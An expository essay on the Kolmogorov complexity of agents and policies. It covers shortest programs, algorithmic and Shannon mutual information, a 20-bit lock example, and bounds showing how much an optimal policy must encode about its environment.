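# The Kolmogorov complexity of an agent and the information it shares with its environment

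## What is the Kolmogorov complexity of an agent?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin came to the idea independently in the 1960s, and it grew into the field of algorithmic information theory. Most of the field's theorems concern strings of zeros and ones, but the idea can also be applied to an agent, meaning any system that receives observations and chooses actions. An agent acts by some rule, and if the agent is a machine, a program can compute that rule. The agent's Kolmogorov complexity is then the length of the shortest program that does so.

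The measure is interesting for agents because an agent that does well by suiting its environment carries information about that environment, and a short program can hold only a little information. A complicated enough environment might therefore force an agent to be complicated too, but it might not if the agent can learn what it needs as it goes along. To find out when each is true, we need exact definitions of "complicated" and "information about".

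### Agents, environments and policies

The usual formal model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) write the exchange between an agent and its environment as a sequence that cycles through an observation, a reward and an action. The reward is a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action from the same history.

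Legg and Hutter leave open how the agent arrives at its actions. Under their definition, the agent π could be an algorithm that prints the digits of √e, or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. If the agent is a machine, then π is a computable function, and π has a shortest program only if it is computable.

Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Fair coins give exactly one head half the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1, and a program for that needs only a few symbols. A longer program could count the heads and change its guess if the coins seemed biased, but the extra code wouldn't help it win more coins if they were fair.

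Much of the theory uses a simpler setting, in which the environment has n states and the agent sees the current state and picks one of m actions by a deterministic rule. A policy is then a function from states to actions. Altair, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, reserves the word "agent" for systems with a fairly specific internal structure, one that represents values and uses them to select outcomes, and says "policy" for anything that may or may not have that structure. In Legg and Hutter's broader usage, a bare list of responses is an agent too. The broader usage is more convenient for measuring complexity because the same measure then applies to every kind of machine.

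### The shortest program for a string

Fix a universal machine U, that is, a computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory. For a finite string x, with l(p) for the length of program p in bits,

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, also require that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that the machine can always detect where a program ends. Most authors now use this condition. It makes programs only slightly longer, since a program that contains an n-bit string can encode the string's length first, which takes roughly 2 log₂ n extra bits.

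Two strings can both be 1,000 bits long, one all zeros and the other a record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A program for the zeros needs a loop, whose code has a fixed size, and the number 1,000, which is ten bits long in binary. Doubling the string to 2,000 zeros adds only one bit to the program, so K grows like log n for a string of n zeros. A program can always produce the coin tosses by containing the whole string and printing it. This takes 1,000 bits for the string, about 20 more to encode its length, and a constant number for the print command.

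A cleverer program could almost never shorten the description of the coin tosses by more than a few bits, as a counting argument shows. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, the share with a description that short is below 2^(−c). For the 1,000 tosses, the chance of a description shorter than 990 bits is under one in 1,024, and for 980 bits it is under one in a million. The only property of U this argument uses is that one description picks out one object, so it applies equally to gzip or any other compressor.

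A string can look random without being complex. The first 1,000 binary digits of π would probably look like coin tosses to anyone who did not recognise them, but a short program can compute them and stop after the 1,000th. K measures the absence of any pattern that a computer could exploit, including patterns that a person would not notice.

There is an obvious worry about the choice of U. A string might have a short program in Java and a long one in LISP. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. Write a Java interpreter in LISP, and put the shortest Java program for x after it. The result is a LISP program that prints x, so K in LISP is at most K in Java plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument runs in the other direction, and hence

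|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages and is the same for every x.

An interpreter of a few hundred thousand bits is negligible next to a string of a billion bits, but not next to a string of 1,000 bits. One can even give a chosen coin-toss string a one-bit program by designing a universal language that reserves a command for it. Grünwald and Vitányi acknowledge that the theory is asymptotic and that a bare statement that one object has complexity b is not very meaningful. The figures of ten and 1,000 bits above are best read as growth rates, log n and n. Similarly, saying that a robot has a complexity of 340 bits conveys almost nothing, but it is meaningful to say that the complexity of a set of robots grows in proportion to the number of rooms.

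Nor can any program compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a second program could take a number m, run through all strings in order, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. This second program has some fixed length c, plus at most about 2 log₂ m bits for the number m. Say c is 5,000 and m is 10,000. The program prints a string of complexity at least 10,000, and it does so from about 5,027 bits, which is a contradiction. (It is the old paradox of "the least number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", put to work.)

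Any program that prints x still shows that K(x) is at most the program's length. Further search can lower this bound, but in general there is no way to tell when it has reached K(x). Lower bounds for individual objects are much harder to prove. Suppose a sound system of axioms can be described in f bits and proves that some string of length n, with n much larger than f, is incompressible. A short program could search the system's proofs for this one and print the string, using only about f + log₂ n bits, which would contradict the proof. So, as Grünwald and Vitányi show, such a system can prove only finitely many strings to be random, even though nearly all strings are.

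One can show that an agent is simple by giving a short program for it, but it is usually impossible to show outright that a particular large agent is complex. Lower bounds on complexity therefore come either from counting and averaging over many agents or environments, or from inequalities that relate one unknown complexity to another.

### What two objects share

The second quantity is conditional complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is the string x with every bit flipped, K(x|y) is a small constant. If y is a separate run of coin tosses, it doesn't help produce x, so K(x|y) is about as large as K(x).

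Algorithmic mutual information is what two objects have in common:

I_K(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both, in a form that keeps them apart. For an example, toss a coin 1,500 times and cut the record into three blocks a, b and c of 500 tosses each. Let x be a followed by b, and let y be b followed by c. Each of x and y has complexity near 1,000 bits, but a program for the pair has to spell out b only once and needs about 1,500. The mutual information is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,500 = 500 bits, the length of the shared block.

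Grünwald and Vitányi define I_K as K(x) − K(x|y*), where y* is the shortest program for y. This is how much shorter the shortest program for x becomes when y* is given. The two definitions of I_K agree to within a constant, by a theorem of Péter Gács from 1974 whose proof is difficult, so swapping x and y changes the result by at most a constant. If y replaces y*, the definitions agree only to within a logarithmic term. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, writes M(x:y) for the same quantity.

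Claude Shannon's older theory, from 1948, also measures information in bits, but it starts from a probability distribution. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

and, to within one bit, it equals the average length of the best possible code for the outcomes of X. Shannon mutual information has the same shape as the algorithmic kind, with H in place of K:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

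The mutual information between two random variables X and Y is the average number of bits that learning Y saves in describing X. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

The two theories can give very different values for a single object. If a source sends one of two messages with equal probability, its entropy is one bit, even if each message is a novel. The best code for 1,000 fair tosses uses 1,000 bits for every outcome, including "all zeros", which has a very short program. Kolmogorov saw his definition as filling a gap here. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) quotes a passage in which he allows that the probabilistic definition suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but doubts that it suits a novel, or the information in a translation relative to its original. A particular robot in a particular warehouse seems closer to the novel,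 because nobody drew the pair from a known distribution.

On average, though, the theories come back together. If P is a computable distribution and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, then

0 ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on P. For mutual information, Grünwald and Vitányi give the corresponding result: the average of I_K(x:y) lies between I(X;Y) − K(P) and I(X;Y) + 2K(P), again up to a constant.

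A coin that lands heads one time in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, so the average complexity of a record of 1,000 tosses is about 469 bits, plus at most the few bits needed to specify "1,000 tosses, one in ten". The theorem also holds for the source with the two novels. Its average complexity is millions of bits while its entropy is one bit, but the difference is within K(P), because any program that computes this distribution has to contain both novels. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) states that averages of algorithmic quantities "typically" match Shannon's. This match depends on K(P) being small relative to the entropy.

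So if the distribution over environments is simple, a theorem about Shannon information over randomly chosen environments carries over to algorithmic information. The result holds only on average and gives no guarantee for any single environment.

### From strings to policies

A policy is a function, so the definition needs a small extension to cover functions. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define the complexity of a computable function f as the length of the shortest program p for which U(p,·) = f(·), so p must give the right output for every input. They suggest thinking of U as a Python interpreter that never runs out of memory and cannot import packages. For a policy π, this length is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(π). If the policy gives probabilities instead of definite actions, the program must compute each probability to any requested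 precision.

With n states and m actions, K(π) for a deterministic policy is at most n log₂ m bits, plus a small overhead for the code that reads the policy from a list. The policy makes one of m choices in each state, so there are m^n policies, and each can be written as a table with n rows that takes n log₂ m bits to list. With 1,000 states and four actions, there are 4^1000 = 2^2000 policies, and the list takes 2,000 bits, two for each state.

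The same counting argument applies to policies, since each program computes at most one policy. Fewer than one policy in a million has a program shorter than 1,980 bits, and fewer than one in 2^1000 has a program shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly every policy is therefore about as complex as its own table.

Exactly how long a lookup table is depends on what it stores. The 2,000-bit list works because the states come in a fixed order, so a row's position identifies its state. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, considers tables that store a code for each input next to its output and search for the match. He derives the shortest possible encoding: an item that appears k times among N entries gets log₂(N/k) bits. For 1,000 states and four equally common actions this comes to about 11 bits for each state and 3 for each action, or 14,000 bits in all. Either way the table grows with the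 number of cases it covers, while a program that computes a rule stays the same length however many inputs it meets. (Harwood's interest is in using this difference to rule out tables as an explanation of behaviour that looks agent-like.)

One policy from the minority is "step towards the goal" on a grid 40 cells wide and 25 high, where the 1,000 cells are the states, the actions are up, down, left and right, and one cell is the goal. If the goal is in another column, the agent moves sideways towards it, and otherwise it moves up or down towards it. In Python this rule is one line of about 80 characters, or 640 bits, which is about a third of the table's 2,000 bits. With a million states, the table takes two million bits, while the line of Python grows by only a few characters. This is the sense in which a rule "may be far shorter" than its table, and it is why comparisons at a single small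 size are weak evidence.

Suppose someone adds walls to the grid, and their positions make the simple rule wrong in certain cells. The program can include a list of exceptions, each taking 12 bits, ten for the cell and two for the correct action. The rule with its exceptions remains shorter than the table up to about 110 exceptions. After that, the program might as well store the table, unless the walls follow a pattern that it can exploit.

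Other policies have short descriptions because similar states call for the same action. Let the 1,000 states be stock levels in a warehouse and the four actions be order sizes. A sensible manager orders most when stock is lowest, so the states fall into four blocks. Describing the policy takes ten bits for each of the three boundaries and five bits to match actions to blocks, which makes 35 bits plus some fixed code. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) generalises this, measuring a policy's description length within a fixed family of codes. It finds that, under its structural assumptions, the description length of an optimal policy is asymptotically the length needed to describe the boundaries between its regions. Because the codes are fixed in advance, these lengths are only upper bounds on K, up to the usual constant.

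A table of actions becomes impractical when the agent's action may depend on its whole history. Suppose an agent receives one bit in each of 20 rounds and chooses among four actions each time. There are 2,097,150 possible observation sequences of length 1 to 20, and a table with an action for each takes about 4.2 million bits. Legg and Hutter's agents face histories of unlimited length, so no finite table can list all their actions, but a finite program may well be able to compute them.

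K also ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to its end is quite short, so perfect chess is simple by this measure, even though the program would take impractically long to choose its first move. Some readers will distrust the measure for this reason. There is a version of K that also counts computing time, but most of the theorems about agents use unmodified K.

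### Behaviour, program and memory

People mean at least three different things by the complexity of an agent, and confusing these meanings makes the theorems easy to misread.

K(π) is the complexity of the agent's behaviour. It is the length of the shortest program that would act the same way as the agent in every state or history, so it does not depend on what is inside the machine. The program p that actually runs the agent can be longer than K(π) by any amount. For example, a machine can follow "step towards the goal" using a 2,000-bit table or a neural network with a million weights, and K(π) is small in both cases. However, p cannot be shorter than K(π), because p is itself one of the programs that produce this behaviour.

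An agent's memory can become much more complex than its program. An agent with a very short program may record everything it sees, and after watching 1,000 coin tosses its memory has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, none of which came from the program. If the agent is deterministic, its program and its history of observations determine its memory, so the memory's complexity is at most the length of the program plus the complexity of that history, up to a constant. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) measures the description length of an agent's archive, the data it has stored, by adding the lengths of a model of the data and a second program that fills in the rest. The agent earns reward for shortening its description of the archive. This description changes as the agent learns, but the agent's original program can stay the same.

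When π is a function of the whole history, it already includes the agent's response to every possible run of experience, so learning does not change π or K(π). Learning changes the agent's policy from then on. For example, in the two-coin game, the player who counts heads will respond to a long run of mostly heads by guessing 2 every time, and to a balanced run by guessing 1, but both responses are part of one fixed π. The policy from then on can be much more complex than π, because it depends on what the agent has seen.

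Kolmogorov complexity can also be confused with what reinforcement learning calls "policy complexity". *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows earlier work in treating policy complexity as the Shannon mutual information between states and actions, I(S;A), which measures how strongly the choice of action depends on the state. For a deterministic policy with four actions, it is at most two bits. The table below compares it with program length for the policies above, assuming that the agent visits all 1,000 states equally often and that the goal is near the middle of the grid.

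| Policy | Bits needed on top of the rule's fixed code | I(S;A) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in every state | 2 | 0 |
| Step towards the goal | about 16 (the goal's cell and the grid's width) | about 1.2 |
| Four blocks with arbitrary boundaries | about 35 | at most 2 |
| One action drawn at random for each state, then kept | about 2,000 | about 2 |

The last two rows can have almost the same I(S;A), although one policy needs about sixty times as many bits as the other. A penalty on I(S;A) pushes an agent towards using the same actions everywhere, but not, in general, towards a short program.

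The main results concern different kinds of complexity. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study behaviour. They calculate the Shannon information between a randomly drawn environment and its optimal policy, and explicitly make no claim about how a machine implements that policy. Ruffini's theorem concerns the shortest programs for regulators, which are devices that keep some output of the world simple or steady. He identifies each regulator with its minimal program, so program length equals K by stipulation, and a needlessly long regulator counts the same as a shorter one that does the same job.

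*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* presents the Touchette–Lloyd inequality as a limit on how far an agent can reduce the entropy of its environment. The agent's term in the inequality is I(X;A), the Shannon information between the environment's initial state X and the action A, which measures the information the agent takes in and acts on. An agent with a tiny program and a good sensor can have a large I(X;A), so the inequality belongs under none of the three headings.

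When an agent learns, the comparison is between its program at the start and its memory later on. The theorems about whether a learner can be both simple and general concern the length of its program before it has any data. Arguments that a preference for simplicity would select agents with goals and models have to be about the particular program, since two programs can behave identically but work quite differently inside.

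The most basic result is that an agent's complexity, K(π), cannot be less than the information the agent holds about its environment. The same bound applies to any program that runs the agent, because such a program is at least K(π) bits long. It does not apply to the agent's memory, which can start out empty and fill up from the environment.

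## Why does information about the environment set a minimum on an agent's complexity?

The proof takes only a few lines. Start with the shortest program that prints both the policy π and the environment μ, and add an instruction to discard the policy. The result is a program for μ alone, so

K(μ) ≤ K(π,μ) + O(1).

Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives the bound:

I_K(π:μ) = K(π) + K(μ) − K(π,μ) ≤ K(π) + O(1).

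Discarding the environment instead shows that the shared information is also at most the environment's complexity, up to a constant: I_K(π:μ) ≤ K(μ) + O(1). Similarly, two books can't have more pages in common than the thinner one has. The inequality is standard for strings, but applying it to a policy and its environment is this report's own step, as are the derivations below without a cited source.

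Both π and μ need finite descriptions here. A policy over n states is a finite table, and so is an environment with n states whose transition probabilities are fractions. Most real numbers have infinitely many digits that no program can compute, and an environment with such numbers as probabilities has no K(μ). An averaged form of the bound, derived below, also covers these environments.

The bound can also include a logarithmic term if mutual information is defined with plain y as the input instead of y's shortest program. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) uses plain y. Grünwald and Vitányi note that logarithmic terms are unavoidable under this definition. For objects of a million bits, the term is on the order of 20 bits.

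The bound also applies to the program p that runs the agent. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that processing a string with a deterministic program q can increase its information about another string by at most K(q) plus a constant. A fixed interpreter can compute the agent's behaviour from p, so p contains at least as much information about the environment as the behaviour does, up to a constant. This is true whether p is a lookup table or a neural network.

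The same theorem also applies to the process that produced the agent. If a design procedure q turns data d into the agent's program, then the program's information about the environment is at most I_K(d:μ) + K(q), up to a constant. So a design procedure cannot build in facts about the environment that neither it nor its data contains, except by luck. If the procedure makes random choices, the chance of gaining k bits is on the order of 2^(−k). For example, a designer who tosses 20 coins to fill in an unknown 20-bit number will get it right about one time in a million.

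Proving that success requires k shared bits therefore also proves that the agent's program is at least about k bits long. Ruffini counts a regulator as containing a model of the world whenever M(W:R), the information shared by world and regulator, is clearly above zero. By the same bound, the regulator must be at least about M(W:R) bits long.

For a particular agent and environment, though, such a proof is usually unattainable when k is large, since it would also prove that K(π) is large. Useful theorems therefore tend to be about most environments, or the average environment.

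### A lock with a 20-bit code

Suppose a lock has a code of 20 binary digits, each chosen by a coin toss. The agent enters 20 digits at a time, and the lock either returns "yes" and opens or returns "no". There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible codes.

To be sure of opening the lock on the first attempt, the agent has to enter the code as its first action. Running the agent's program for one step therefore produces the code, so K(π) is at least K(code), up to a constant. The counting argument for coin tosses shows that fewer than one code in 2^k has a complexity below 20 − k bits. So for nearly every code, the agent needs about 20 built-in bits.

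Now suppose the agent gets T attempts. Every failed attempt gives the same feedback, so a deterministic policy amounts to a fixed list of guesses, and each program can open at most T of the 2^20 possible locks. There are fewer than 2^b programs shorter than b bits, and together they open fewer than 2^b × T locks. If we set b = 20 − log₂ T − k, then fewer than one lock in 2^k has a successful program shorter than b bits.

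A program can reach this minimum, not counting its fixed code. If T is a power of two, the 2^20 codes can be divided into 2^20/T blocks of T consecutive codes, so a block's number takes 20 − log₂ T bits. A program that contains the number of the right block can try all T codes in it. Doubling the number of attempts halves the number of blocks, which saves one bit.

The information bound gives the same figure. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that if x belongs to a finite set S, then K(x|S) is at most log₂|S| plus a constant, since x's position in S identifies it. The agent's T guesses form such a set, so describing the code given the policy takes at most about log₂ T bits. A typical code must therefore share at least about 20 − log₂ T bits with the policy. With 1,024 attempts, for instance, the policy can store the first ten digits of the code and search for the other ten.

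| Built-in bits about the code | Most attempts needed | Average attempts | Longest time, at one attempt a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | about 524,000 | about 12 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 512 | about 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 second |

The first ten bits save the agent up to 12 days, and the next ten save it up to 17 minutes.

The first column leaves out the loop that enters the codes. In an ordinary programming language, the loop might take a few hundred bits, so "about 20 bits" leaves out a constant larger than 20. The 20-bit lock keeps the arithmetic simple. With a 20,000-bit code, the loop would be negligible, but searching for even 100 missing digits would be hopeless.

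Attempts are a poor substitute for built-in bits because each failed attempt provides so little information. A "no" to the first guess rules out one code in a million, which provides about 0.0000014 bits. If the lock returned "higher" or "lower" instead, an agent with no built-in bits about the code could find it in at most 21 attempts by halving the range each time.

### How complex does a successful agent need to be?

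An agent also never needs to be much more complex than its environment and goal together, because a full description of the two is enough to work out what to do. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a result of this kind for deterministic environments with computable rules. The simplest optimal policy over t steps has a complexity of at most K(μ) + K(t), up to a constant, where μ is the environment, including the rewards and any other agents.

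We can separate the goal g, which consists of the reward rule and the number of steps, from the rest of the environment. The bound then becomes

K(π*) ≤ K(μ) + K(g) + O(1),

where π* is the first optimal policy in some fixed ordering. To prove it, write a program that contains the shortest programs for μ and g and does the following:

1. It lists every possible policy for t steps, in the fixed order.
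2. It simulates each policy in μ and adds up the reward.
3. It picks the first policy with the highest total, and acts on it.

The code for listing, simulating and comparing has a fixed length, and everything else comes from μ and g. The number of steps adds very little, since specifying even a million steps takes only about 30 bits.

One of the proof's two conditions is that the list of policies is finite. A finite horizon guarantees this when there are finitely many observations and actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), which studies how far a machine could compute an idealised optimal agent, also notes that only finitely many policies differ over the first m interactions, so an optimal one has a finite encoding.

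The other condition is that the program can compare totals exactly. If rewards are real numbers that the program can only approximate, and two policies have equal totals, computing more digits will never establish that the totals are equal. The same problem arises in *On the Computability of AIXI* when actions tie, and the paper's general result allows the optimal policy to be one level harder to compute than the values it depends on. Hernández-Orallo assumes that rewards are fractions, which can be compared exactly. If the transition probabilities are fractions too, the proof also works for environments that involve chance, because each policy's expected reward is then a finite sum of fractions.

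Since a fixed program computes π* from μ and g, K(π*|μ,g) is a constant. Hence, up to logarithmic terms,

I_K(π*:μ|g) = K(π*|g) − K(π*|μ,g) ≈ K(π*|g),

where I_K(π*:μ|g) is the information that the policy and the environment share when the goal is already given. The policy's complexity given the goal therefore equals its information about the environment.

The words "given the goal" are necessary because a goal can contain facts about the environment. An agent whose goal is "enter 01101…", with all 20 digits written out, gets the code's 20 bits from the goal, whereas "open the lock" gives it none of them.

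This equality does not make π* the simplest successful policy. Suppose the goal is to open the lock within 1,024 attempts, and policies are ordered numerically by their first guess, then their second, and so on. Unless the code is all zeros, the first successful policy enters twenty zeros 1,023 times and then the correct code. Its complexity and its information about the lock are both about 20 bits, although ten would have been enough.

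A program can instead find one of the simplest successful policies if it is also given L, the length of the shortest program that prints a successful policy when given the goal. Given L, μ and g, a search program can run all programs of length L in parallel until one prints a successful policy. Specifying L takes on the order of log L bits, so the resulting policy's complexity exceeds its information about the environment by no more than that. Once the goal is given, almost all the complexity of at least one of the simplest successful policies is therefore information about the environment. For the lock, the block search with its ten built-in bits is one such policy.

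So an environment with short rules, such as chess, never requires a complex policy. But the proof relies on unlimited computing time, and Hernández-Orallo warns that his matching bound for action sequences would fail for some complexity measures that take time into account.

### Why a complex agent may carry no information

The lower bound cannot be run backwards to estimate how much an agent's program contains about its environment. The difference between the two quantities is, up to a constant,

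K(π) − I_K(π:μ) = K(π|μ*),

where μ* is the shortest program for the environment. This is the number of bits it takes to specify the policy for someone who already has that program, and it can be arbitrarily large.

The agent with the full code built in could also be given 50 further entries to make after the lock has opened, each consisting of 20 coin tosses. Its policy's complexity would then rise from about 20 bits to about 1,020, while its information about the lock would stay at 20 bits. Both versions open the lock at the first attempt, so we can't tell them apart by their success. An agent can also be complex and carry almost no information about its environment. A policy that assigns one of four actions at random to each of 1,000 states has a complexity of about 2,000 bits, but the chance that it shares k bits with an independently chosen environment is only of the order of 2^(−k).

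Irrelevant detail doesn't have to be random. A delivery robot that works in Osaka could have a street map of Lyon built in. Its program would be long and full of accurate facts about the world, but few of them would concern the streets it drives on. Even a map of the right place contains a lot of irrelevant detail. In a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, Kolmogorov observes that a map gives considerable information about a region, but that the microscopic structure of its paper and ink has no relation to that of the ground. A complete physical description of the map would be mostly about paper and ink. An agent's size is therefore weak evidence of how much of its environment it models.

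A complex environment doesn't require a complex agent either. If the reward is the same in every state, every policy is optimal, including "always take the first action", so success requires no information, however complex the environment is. Harwood and colleagues rule out this case by requiring that the reward function not be constant, which is the only restriction they place on it.

Hernández-Orallo gives a less trivial example. An environment produces an incompressible sequence of bits, and the agent does best by repeating each one. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's actions have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, nearly all of it shared with the environment. But the policy "copy the last observation" is one line of code and works equally well for every such sequence, so it contains no information about this particular sequence. He concludes that the complexity of the environment gives no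 lower bound on the difficulty of the task. He prefers to measure difficulty by the complexity of policies, partly because the complexity of the actions would make this easy task look hard.

The minimum also depends on what counts as success. In a made-up example that Hernández-Orallo plots, earning the highest reward takes a policy of complexity 30, but policies of complexity 14 do almost as well. The task therefore requires 30 bits only if success means earning the highest reward. With the lock, the minimum falls by one bit each time the number of allowed attempts doubles.

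### The bound on average

Let X be an environment drawn at random from some distribution, and let Π be the policy that a designer builds for it, chosen from a finite set. Then

E[K(Π)] ≥ H(Π) ≥ I(X;Π),

where E[K(Π)] is the average length of the shortest program for the policy.

The left-hand inequality is Shannon's coding theorem. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the shortest programs form a code for the policies, and no code of this kind has an average length below the entropy. The right-hand inequality follows from I(X;Π) = H(Π) − H(Π|X), because H(Π|X), the uncertainty that remains about the policy once the environment is known, cannot be negative. Both results are in Grünwald and Vitányi, but combining them into a bound on agents is original to this text.

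The averaged bound has no unknown constant and holds in any programming language whose programs mark their own ends. A language could reserve a one-bit command for the agent that opens one particular lock, but the programs for other locks would have to be longer to make room for it. If the code is uniformly random and the agent must always succeed within T attempts, then H(X|Π) is at most log₂ T, because the code is one of T guesses. I(X;Π), and therefore the average program length, is then at least 20 − log₂ T.

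This bound applies to an average, so it guarantees nothing about any single case. If the lock's code is all zeros, a short program can open the lock at once. For a code of a million digits, that program would need only a few dozen bits besides the program's fixed code, while the average would be at least a million. The algorithmic bound handles this exception correctly, because a lock whose code is all zeros has a low K(μ), so there is little information about it to share.

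If the designer always builds the same policy for the same environment, then H(Π|X) is zero and H(Π) equals I(X;Π). This is the averaged counterpart of the result for π*. In the setting of Harwood and colleagues, for example, an environment has exactly one optimal policy with probability one, and all m^n policies are equally likely to be optimal, so the entropy and the information are equal. Because the transition probabilities are real numbers, almost none of these environments has a finite program. The averaged bound still applies, because it uses the complexity of the policy but not of the environment.

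If the designer adds random padding, H(Π) again exceeds I(X;Π). For the lock agent with 1,000 extra coin tosses, H(Π) is 1,020 bits and I(X;Π) is 20 bits.

The averaged bound concerns only what the designer fits to the environment in advance. If the designer builds the same agent for every environment, H(Π) = 0 and the inequality sets no minimum on the program's length, even if the agent later learns a great deal from its observations.

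## How much does an optimal policy reveal about its environment?

To turn information into program length with the averaged bound, we need a value for I(X;Π), the information that a policy shares with a random environment. Harwood and colleagues calculate this value exactly for a large class of problems. With n states and m actions, the optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits about its environment, whichever states the reward favours. For 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits, the full length of the policy's table.

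The policy is again a deterministic function from states to actions. The environment is a set of transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), each giving the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. The reward depends only on the state and is not constant. An observer who knows the reward rule but nothing about the transition probabilities starts with a uniform distribution over all possible environments. The theorem gives the amount of information this observer gains about the environment from learning which policy is optimal.

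### Three states and two actions

With three states and two actions, a and b, there are 2³ = 8 policies, so the theorem gives 3 bits. The environment has 12 free numbers, because each of the six state–action pairs has three probabilities that must add up to one.

Let the reward be 0.9 in state 3 and 0.1 in the other two. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that only the reward after one step counts, and that the agent may start in any state. The best action in each state is then the one more likely to lead to state 3. Here is one possible environment:

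| State | Chance of reaching state 3 with a | Chance of reaching state 3 with b | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | a |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | b |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | a |

The optimal policy is "aba". If we swap all the transition probabilities of a and b in state 1, the optimal policy becomes "bba". This swap pairs each environment where "aba" is optimal with exactly one where "bba" is optimal, and it leaves volumes unchanged because it only exchanges coordinates. Similar swaps connect any two of the eight policies, so each policy is optimal in exactly one eighth of the space. Learning the optimal policy therefore gives 3 bits of information about the environment.

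Three bits is little information about 12 numbers. Before learning the policy, the observer expects each action to lead from state 1 to state 3 with probability 0.33. After learning that a is the better action there, the observer expects 0.47 for a and 0.20 for b. This doesn't rule out any single value for either probability. For example, a's could still be 0.01 if b's were lower.

### The proof for longer horizons

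The swap still works when later rewards count, although the three comparisons are then no longer separate. The value of reaching state 1 depends on what the agent will do there.

Given any two policies, π₁ and π₂, we can construct a new environment by swapping the transition probabilities of the two actions they choose in every state where they disagree. In the new environment, π₂ moves between states with the same probabilities that π₁ had in the old one, so it earns the same reward. Every other policy in the old environment also has a counterpart in the new one that earns the same reward. Therefore, if π₁ was optimal in the old environment, π₂ is optimal in the new one. The argument applies to any measure of success that depends on the policy only through the probabilities of moving from state to state.

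The proof also has to deal with ties. If two policies were both optimal throughout some region with positive volume, the m^n parts would overlap, and an optimal policy would reveal less. For each pair of policies, Harwood and colleagues treat the difference between the two scores as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is real analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Similarly, a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots.

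Ties between two policies therefore have zero volume if the policies' scores differ in at least one environment. To construct such an environment, we choose a state where the policies disagree and make π₁'s action there lead straight to the state with the highest reward. Every other action, in every state, leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. π₁ then scores higher than π₂. There are finitely many pairs of policies (28 in the example), so all the ties together also have zero volume.

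The m^n policies thus divide the space of environments, with volume V, into m^n parts of equal volume. Whichever policy turns out to be optimal, the observer learns

log₂ V − log₂(V/m^n) = n log₂ m bits.

The theorem covers three ways of adding up reward, and only the argument that the scores are analytic changes:

- With discounting, where later rewards count less by a constant factor per step, the total is a geometric series of matrices. Its sum is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities.
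- With a finite number of steps, the total is simply a polynomial.
- With reward averaged over unlimited time, the proof first leaves out environments where some transition probability is zero, which have no volume. In the rest, the share of time spent in each state settles to a fixed value, again a ratio of polynomials.

The finite case has one exception. If the agent in the example always starts in state 1 and only the next reward counts, its choices in states 2 and 3 never matter, so the optimal choice reveals one bit instead of three. The exception disappears with at least two steps. The finite result also concerns the best fixed rule. An agent that could track the number of steps left might do better by changing its action near the end.

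### Which priors give the full amount?

No distribution over environments can give more than n log₂ m bits, because there are only m^n policies. Harwood and colleagues show that any prior whose probability density stays the same when the actions are relabelled reaches this limit, not just the uniform prior. For example, a prior could favour environments where each action has one very likely outcome, provided it treats all the actions alike.

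The relabelling has to work separately in each state, because the swap in the proof may change the labels in some states and not in others. This is a strong condition. On a grid, "up" has a similar effect in every cell, so a prior over grid worlds would give almost no weight to an environment where "up" and "left" were swapped in a single cell. Scrambling the names of the four actions once for the whole grid would not fix this. The prior must also have a density, which rules out priors confined to deterministic environments. In a deterministic world with three states, two randomly chosen actions lead to the same state a third of the time, so ties are common.

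### Most of these environments have no short optimal policy

Harwood and colleagues calculate only Shannon information, but their theorem leads to a result about program length when we add the counting argument. Fewer than 2^b policies have a program shorter than b bits, and each policy is optimal in a share m^(−n) of the environments. Setting b = n log₂ m − c gives

P( K(Π) < n log₂ m − c ) < 2^(−c).

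With 1,000 states and four actions, a table of a policy's action in each state takes 2,000 bits. Fewer than one environment in a million has an optimal policy with a program shorter than 1,980 bits, so in nearly all of these environments, no optimal policy has a program much shorter than its table.

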